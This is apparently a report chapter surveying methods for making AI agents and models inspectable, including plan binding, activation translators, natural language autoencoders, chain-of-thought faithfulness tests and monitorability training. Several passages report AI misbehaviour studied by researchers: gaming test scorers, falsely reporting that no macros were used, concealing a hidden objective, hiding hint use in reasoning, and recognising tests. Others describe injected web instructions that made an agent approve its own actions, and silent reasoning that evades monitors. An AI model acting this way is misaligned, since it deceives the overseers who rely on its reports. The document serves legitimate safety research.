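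Designers can make a plan binding by having a separate program control the order of the work. When Oota and colleagues did this, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding tasks. The best method for the household tasks tried several complete plans and kept the most promising result, so some of the gain on those tasks probably comes from extra attempts. Still, binding the agent to its plan did not have to lower the success rate, and it ensured that the plan shown on the screen was the one that controlled the work.

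A plan step such as "find the cheapest ticket" leaves the agent a lot of freedom. Mozannar and colleagues report that their agents often did more within a step than its description suggested, so a user who wants to know what happened has to read the actions as well as the plan.

### Narrow modules with readable messages

Another way to make an agent's work visible is to divide it among parts that have to communicate openly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants, recommends research on systems built from narrow modules that have no direct knowledge of each other. It says that a module that sees only a small task is less able to detect and evade human oversight, and that people or programs can monitor the messages between modules.

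In the delivery robot, one module might estimate how crowded each street is and send "Main road: 14 pedestrians per minute" to a second module that chooses the route. An engineer could change the 14 to 2 and see whether the robot switches to the main road. If it doesn't, either the number of pedestrians wasn't decisive or the route module is getting the information another way, such as directly from the camera.

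The Consensus noted in May 2025 that there had been little empirical research on how controllable such systems are. Some later systems have part of the recommended structure. The tool that He and colleagues built assigns subtasks to separate agents for code, mathematics, search and common sense, and shows the messages that pass between them. But their experiments measured how well people and language models repaired plans, not whether someone reading the messages would notice an agent working against its users, which is the main safety benefit proposed in the Consensus.

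A readable message can still pass on a mistake, for example if the street module has counted statues as pedestrians. Somebody has to check for such errors, but dividing the system makes them easier to locate because an engineer can compare each message with the facts.

### Forgotten goals and unacceptable methods

A report based on named goals can't include a goal that the designers forgot. Suppose the robot often blocks the pavement for people in wheelchairs, and its reward doesn't cover this. The values for safety, battery and speed still add up exactly to the total, so the report looks complete. A concept bottleneck with a side channel at least leaves an unexplained remainder that might prompt someone to look further.

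A short public list of goals makes a missing goal easier to spot. A wheelchair user can read "safety, battery, speed" and see what is missing, which a single score would not show. They could also ask for a plan that avoids narrow pavements and find out how much longer the trip would take. These remedies work only if the people affected can see the list or ask for the other plan.

A system can also pursue a goal from the list in a way its users would reject. The Singapore Consensus describes an AI system that was supposed to solve programming problems. It found weaknesses in the scoring and passed the tests without solving the problems. A report that it was "maximising the test score" would have been accurate. Similarly, if the robot's safety score counts only the collisions its sensors register, a route where the sensors work badly may look safer. The report would then give "+6 for safety"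 as the reason for taking a more dangerous route.

People need to see an agent's means as well as its ends, which is the point of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy. Plans and action logs show some of this, and requiring approval lets people stop an unacceptable action before it happens. In Magentic-UI, developers mark each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

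The system's protections also included isolating the agent from the user's files and accounts. Mozannar and colleagues tested the protections with 24 attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and none succeeded. With the protections switched off, hidden instructions got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval step therefore protects users only if the agent can't give the approval itself.

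## Can a model's internal state be put into plain language?

An agent's plan and action log leave out anything its model has computed but not written down. Suppose the bed allocator ran on a language model, and an engineer suspected it was treating last week's flu tests as current. The engineer could search thousands of features for one that seems to mean "recent test result". It would be quicker to give the model's activations to a second system and ask, "Does the model treat this test as current?"

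Several groups have trained language models to translate another model's activations into ordinary language, by describing them or answering questions about them. These translators are post-hoc tools and aren't part of the computation they report on.

### Learning from hidden instructions

Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA in 2024. To train a translator, they needed activations paired with questions whose answers they already knew. They got these from conversations in which a model followed a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The training works as follows:

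1. Record the model's activations at one layer during part of the conversation, which need not include the instruction.
2. Insert them into a copy of the model, where the numbers for ordinary words would go, and add a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
3. Adjust the copy's weights to make the right answer more probable.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of training. In one, the translator answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, it receives the activations for up to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply examples of the second kind. The full training set had about a million examples.

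An activation oracle adds each activation to its own internal state at a placeholder:

new state = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's state, v is the activation from the other model, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then |h| is 5, v / |v| is (0, 1), and the new state is (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size, and even the difference between two models' activations.

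The main tests used models that had learned something they wouldn't state. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. Other models followed an encoded instruction while hiding it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier tools at revealing which gender a model assumed its user to be. But on one of the three tests, simply prompting the model to continue a text beginning with words like "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

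In another test, the researchers fine-tuned six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An auditing agent then used the oracle's description to guess what had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, which corresponds to naming the subject of the bad advice. An existing tool scored the same but needed about 100 trial runs for tuning, while the oracle needed none.

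A harder test used facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. The researchers taught these facts to a model, then asked the oracle about them, giving it only the activations for "My name is Maria Silva" or a similar sentence. Oracles for three openly available models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training and more than 80% for the models themselves when asked directly. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, reached 35%. The oracles may have missed so many answers because a model doesn't necessarily recall someone's favourite food when it reads their name.

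Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and don't signal when they are unsure.

### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An activation oracle gives an answer without showing what it relied on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce built a system that answers from a list of concepts people can inspect. An encoder scores 32,768 concepts at each token and keeps the 16 highest. A decoder, a modified copy of the model, receives only these concepts and the question. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't tailor the list to it.

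Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. The researchers cut web texts into runs of three 16-token pieces. The model reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations for the second, and the decoder tries to predict the third:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens of the third piece, concepts)

Training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps predict the text. An extra loss revives concepts that have fallen out of use. Without it, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model had assumed about a user, such as their job. An automated system wrote a description of each concept.

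One study compared a concept decoder, which relies on a list of concepts, with a LatentQA translator trained on the same data and with asking the model itself. One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the concept decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. With a more complicated disguise, removing the concept list more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the list had left out useful information.

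In another test, the model had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick. Both LatentQA and the concept decoder revealed the hint much more often than the model did. But because the hint was in the prompt, either method could have succeeded just by recovering the prompt's text.

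The list of concepts lets people check surprising answers. When the model refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the list included a concept whose description mentioned legal or formal contexts. That description also mentioned full stops and future events, so the concept's presence is weak support for the decoder's explanation.

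A second case is more convincing. The model often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of such cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, which confirms that the model was using this information.

The list can also be long. With 16 concepts per token, a 50-token prompt can produce up to 800 entries, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

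### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An inspector who doesn't suspect a problem won't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained translators at Anthropic that describe an activation without any question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under inspection:

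1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and trains the reconstructor to make the match closer.

The researchers measure success by

share explained = 1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation

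If the two errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the share explained is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To start them off in plain language, the researchers first trained both on summaries of what a language model would need to keep track of in a text, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

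The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such data.

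The method can also reveal tendencies a model hides. In training, Claude Mythos Preview used macros (short names for longer pieces of code) after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its visible output did not.

For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model was first trained on fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover the root cause of this behavior.

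Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had not reliably made possible. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which included the fake documents, search alone worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, because the text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

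The descriptions contain many false statements, and the rate did not fall during training. Given a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because nobody has a correct description of a model's internal state to compare against.

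### What a language model can put into words

A translator may find information in a model that the model couldn't report itself. To find out what a model can report, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. It involves no second language model. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations would alter the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a table, J. The score of each token y for an activation h is then roughly

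score(y) = (J × h) · w(y)

where w(y) is the token's output weights. The highest scores belong to words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next. Averaging over many texts removes effects that are specific to one of them.

Each word in the model's vocabulary has a direction in each layer. The researchers examined the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. They then tested whether these activations do more than help the model produce words.

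In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

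Another experiment split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside this set and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation. The researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Swapping only the inside parts of two sports put the new sport among the model's five likeliest answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping only the outside parts. On two-step questions, swapping the inside parts produced the intended answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside parts. The outside parts' success rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped them from influencing the inside parts at later layers.

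Most of what a model represents lies outside the set, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in whole activations. Much of the rest concerns grammar and bookkeeping. But the boundary depends on the task as well as the kind of information:

- **Language.** The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French". The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Yet it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it.
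- **Line length.** When the model continued a text with short lines, it broke them at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Exchanging the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

The model can therefore use information without holding it in a reportable form, and convert it when someone asks. A model may still have information that the lens doesn't show. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

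These results also show that questioning the model afterwards may change what it represents. A translator can avoid this problem by working from activations recorded before the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a related argument for their method, that a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole text.

### Is the translator reading or guessing?

A correct answer doesn't prove that a translator read it from the activations. Suppose the inspected model processes a text that mentions Japan, and someone asks the translator which currency the country uses. The translator might recover the word "Japan" from the activations and supply "yen" from its own knowledge. The answer would then not show whether the inspected model's activations encoded the currency.

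In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions from earlier studies. They trained a LatentQA-style translator for Llama 3 and compared it with an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw the text but no activations. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the ordinary copy only this reconstruction. The table shows the share of correct answers.

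| Question | Translator | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The translator did better on athletes but had no advantage overall, so high scores on these questions can't show that a translator reads anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also tested translators with knowledge the inspected model lacked, and found that these translators made up answers from their own knowledge.

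The best defence is to ask about facts that neither the prompt nor the translator contains. Activation oracles do fairly well on such questions. They start as copies of the original model, and researchers teach the secret words and the invented biographies only to a separate copy. An oracle can't have learned Maria Silva's favourite food in training, so 14% or 35% correct is evidence that it reads some information from the activations. LatentQA translators scored close to chance on an earlier version of this test. The test with encoded instructions is less conclusive, since the prompt contains the instruction in coded form and an oracle might recover and decode it.

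The natural language autoencoder in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 lacks this protection. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had also learned about the fictional Oxford study. When it described a chocolate recipe as a known bias of reward models, it may have drawn this from the activation or from its own training. The description is useful to an auditor either way, because the knowledge came from the model, but it doesn't prove that this knowledge influenced the recipe.

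Other researchers have developed controls for particular kinds of guessing:

- **Same words, different context.** *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives an oracle activations for identical tokens that came from different contexts. For example, the word "bank" might follow a passage about rivers or one about loans. An oracle that only recovers the tokens will answer the same way both times. The paper's improved oracles did significantly better on this test.
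- **Order of the options.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results. This cancels any preference for the option mentioned last.
- **Mismatched graders.** *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies a grader designed for one hidden habit to models trained to have another. The score shows how often vague descriptions count as correct by chance.

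A translator can also miss something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training gave oracles blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

As with probes, even an accurate reading may describe information that the model doesn't use, so it needs testing by intervention. With a natural language autoencoder, a researcher can edit a description and have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference Δ between them then gives the direction in which to change the model:

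new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme about a carrot that Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

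That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The prompt asked for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model almost always chose an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

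When nobody can check an answer directly, researchers can test whether it changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a safety or ability test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description of the model's internal state at those tokens referred to a test. Only 4% of transcripts from one set of ordinary coding sessions were counted. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

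When researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate at which the descriptions indicated that the model recognized a test moved in the expected direction on all six tests where they tried both. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic did not raise the rate on any of 11 tests, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rate therefore seems to track something real, but its exact values mean little. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the descriptions indicated recognition less often than the model's own words did.

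### Fitting a translator to a model

A translator has to be matched to the model it reads. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from a different developer, to read Llama 3's activations, it answered 0% to 20% of questions correctly, depending on the type of question. Activation oracles still work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. Natural language autoencoders appear to as well, though their developers haven't studied this carefully.

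None of these methods makes the inspected model more readable. Shani classifies even the Jacobian lens as post-hoc, although its word directions are part of the model's own computation and can be used to intervene on it. Transluce's concept list is part of the decoder, not the model. Deleting "legal liability" from the list could change the decoder's explanation of a refusal, but the model would still refuse.

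Activation oracles take fairly little compute to train. Training one took about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. For a natural language autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage of training alone took 576 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The autoencoder also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it to describe every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

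Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried turning their verbalisers into oracles that answer questions. These oracles did better than ones with no earlier training on activations, but a method that needs less compute, similar to the token prediction that Karvonen and colleagues used, was often just as good. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%.

Results can also depend on the implementation. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and trained model, although Li and colleagues had trained working versions of their own. An engineer who wants to ask questions about the bed allocator's activations should therefore first test the translator on that model, using records with known flu test dates and identically worded results.

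## Do reports stay accurate when models are trained on them?

The report that most people now see from an AI system is its visible reasoning, the steps a language model writes before its answer. Unlike an activation oracle's description, which comes from outside the model, visible reasoning can be part of the model's computation. The model processes its own earlier tokens as it produces each new one, so a sum on line two can affect the answer on line ten. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer.

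Suppose the bed allocator runs on a language model, and a senior doctor has written in the notes that she would keep the single room free. The visible reasoning might cover the fever, the cough and the number of rooms but omit her comment, even though the allocator would have released the room if she hadn't written it. The ward manager would then read a sensible argument that leaves out the deciding reason.

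### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by planting the comment themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
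4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The score is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are low, but models without reasoning training probably do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

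Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. It also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint states | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
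| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag marks this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double its earlier figure, but the increase is poor evidence of progress. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed since 2025. The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

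A product that showed only the final answer would hide most of the model's acknowledgements of the hint. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Part of that gap may be due to the prompt, which asked the model only to select an answer.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but an allocator would get most of its information by looking up records. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, compared hints from users' messages with hints from tool calls. They gave 15 open models signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and then asked for an opinion. In both cases, the signs were either a plain summary or raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preference.

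The researchers then checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

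To see how often a reader would miss the influence, Gema and colleagues calculate

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of them, the unrecorded cases make up 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6). Some of those answers may have matched the user's preference for other reasons, so the figure could overstate hidden influence. The comparison between channels is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

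Planted cues also test only the influences that researchers think of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue, such as when a model argues for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

However, a model can fail hint tests and still write useful reasoning on harder tasks. It can copy a professor's answer without any working, but may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that reading a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the ability to monitor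 reasoning an opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile.

### Why a reward can change the words alone

Developers might reward a model for reasoning that people approve of. Suppose the allocator scores better in training when it relies on out-of-date flu tests, because the hospital's past staff often relied on them too. The developers don't want this, so they subtract 2 points whenever a reader finds the model relying on those tests in its reasoning.

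| What the allocator does | Task score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses old tests and writes that it does | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Stops using old tests | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Uses old tests and doesn't mention them | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training favours whatever scores highest, which here is the third row. The penalty has removed the evidence of the behaviour but not the behaviour itself. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it never applies to the third row.

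*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that found that training pressure on visible reasoning can make it less informative. It adds that ordinary training gives little protection. Ordinary training shapes the reasoning to help produce a high-scoring answer, and a detail that only a monitor needs may not raise the score.

Several groups have nevertheless tried to train for better reports, each with its own safeguard against this problem.

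### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a strong model only for correct answers made its solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them. The team then trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model could verify.

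The training runs in rounds. The weaker model, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The strong model then plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and in the "sneaky" role, when the verifier accepts an incorrect one. As a safeguard, the sneaky solutions become training material for the next verifier, which makes it less likely to accept an argument that fooled the previous one.

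As training went on, people also became better at checking the helpful solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. But the strong model's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded it only for correct answers. For example, if that simpler training had raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, the checkable version would have reached about 50%.

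The method needs problems with known answers, because without them nobody can label the verifier's examples. It also makes solutions easy to check without making them faithful to how the model reached its answer. A clear proof that the answer is 12 is useful even if the model got 12 some other way. But the ward manager wants to know why the allocator made its choice, and a valid argument for that choice may not be the reason the allocator made it.

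### A separate reward for confessing

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) describes a method that leaves the model's answer and reasoning alone and asks afterwards for another report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A judge scores the confession only for honesty.

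As a safeguard, the confession's score does not affect the answer's score. In the allocator example, the answer that uses old tests keeps its 10 points whatever the confession contains. An honest confession adds points, and a false one gains nothing unless it fools the judge. The researchers therefore assume that telling the truth is the easiest way to score well. That assumption seems more plausible for obvious violations than for subtle ones.

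They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This means it would have confessed to 78% of its violations if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in 10%. Training made its confessions modestly more honest.

A model can confess only to violations it can recognise. If the allocator mistakes an old test for a current one, its confession may sincerely state that it followed every rule. The judge may also miss the error unless it can compare the dates.

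### Reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output, without asking any monitor for an opinion. For each question, the model writes several reasoning texts, each followed by an answer. The reward for one text is

[log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average p(answer | each of the reasoning texts))] / length of answer

Suppose the model writes four reasoning texts and follows one of them with the one-token answer "hold". "Hold" has a probability of 0.9 after that text and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If "hold" were equally probable after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

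The training also gives no extra reward for improving texts that are already in the most informative quarter, which concentrates it on the worst ones. It penalizes the model if a given piece of reasoning starts leading to different answers than before. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases meanings that readers wouldn't recognize.

In one experiment, researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to use fewer tokens in its reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, this lowered a language model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

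Another experiment started from a small coding model that had been trained against a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheating at first and 37.4% after the new training, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the model was instead rewarded for longer reasoning, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length explains little of the improvement. This suggests that some of the damage is reversible, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating after the new training.

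The reward measures whether reasoning predicts an answer, which it can do without explaining the answer. For example, the text "I will hold the room" predicts the decision perfectly but gives the manager no reason for it. The reward alone couldn't rule this out, so the researchers' separate ratings of completeness are important.

### Readings from inside the model as a reward

A developer can also bypass the model's words and reward a reading of its activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire, an interpretability company, to reduce the number of facts that Google's Gemma 3 12B invents in long answers. They used four probes, which had learned from the judgements of a stronger model with web search:

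1. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is invented.
2. When that probability is high, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. A third probe scores withdrawals and a fourth scores corrections. A language model also scores whether the response is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.
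4. Training adjusts the model towards responses with high rewards.

The probes that give the reward read only the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text from the model being trained. If they read the trained model directly, training could shift its activations to get high scores without making the text more accurate. The frozen copy ensures that the trained model can affect the scores only through what it writes. Training could still produce wording that raises the scores without being more accurate, which is one reason for the extra check on readability.

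The complete system reduced invented facts by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model writing more truthful first drafts. Another 13 came from repairing individual claims, and 35 came from putting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. With the same probes and repairs but no new training, the original model reduced invented facts by roughly 31%.

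The probes caught only 56% of the invented facts, and the model handled 42% of the ones they caught badly. But it made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just learned to say less. Using the probes was about 90 times cheaper than having the stronger model judge every response, which would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps.

The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as they had before training, which suggests that training hadn't made them less reliable. Prasad and colleagues accept that this could change with more training. They also used the same stronger model to label the probes' training data and to measure the results, so any systematic error in its judgements would affect both.

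### When a gauge becomes a target

Critics object to using a probe to reward a model during training, even when it works, because auditors then can't use that probe to get evidence that the training hasn't influenced. Similarly, if a hospital pays its wards for short recorded waiting times, the recorded times may fall because patients wait less or because staff start the clock later. The hospital has to measure the waits another way to find out which happened.

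Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this a real tension and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while testing tools can be slow because developers need them only before release. The essay therefore proposes reserving translators such as activation oracles for testing. It describes all such solutions as hypothetical for now.

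The split helps only if the two sets of tools can fail separately. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. If training moved some information into a form that breaks this assumption, the training tool and the testing tool could both miss it. The testing tool would also gradually lose its independence if developers retrained the model every time it failed the test and released the first version that passed, because they would be selecting for the test result even without rewarding the model for it directly.

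Models built to be inspectable have a similar problem. Steerling-8B is trained to make its concept variables match their labels, but this doesn't rule out leakage, so its concept layer also needs tests that weren't used in training.

### Harder problems with less on the page

The methods above try to improve what a model writes, but during 2026 models came to need less writing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

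The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes. An outside estimate using a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

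A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out intermediate results improves as the base model gets better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence linking this ability to better text prediction. It also mentions press reports that Astra passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly.

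This trend is hard to avoid because developers can't easily give up better prediction, the main aim of pretraining, to keep the reasoning visible. Wang and colleagues caution that the ability to solve problems without writing is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, because a model that can work silently may still write out its reasoning. They still expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

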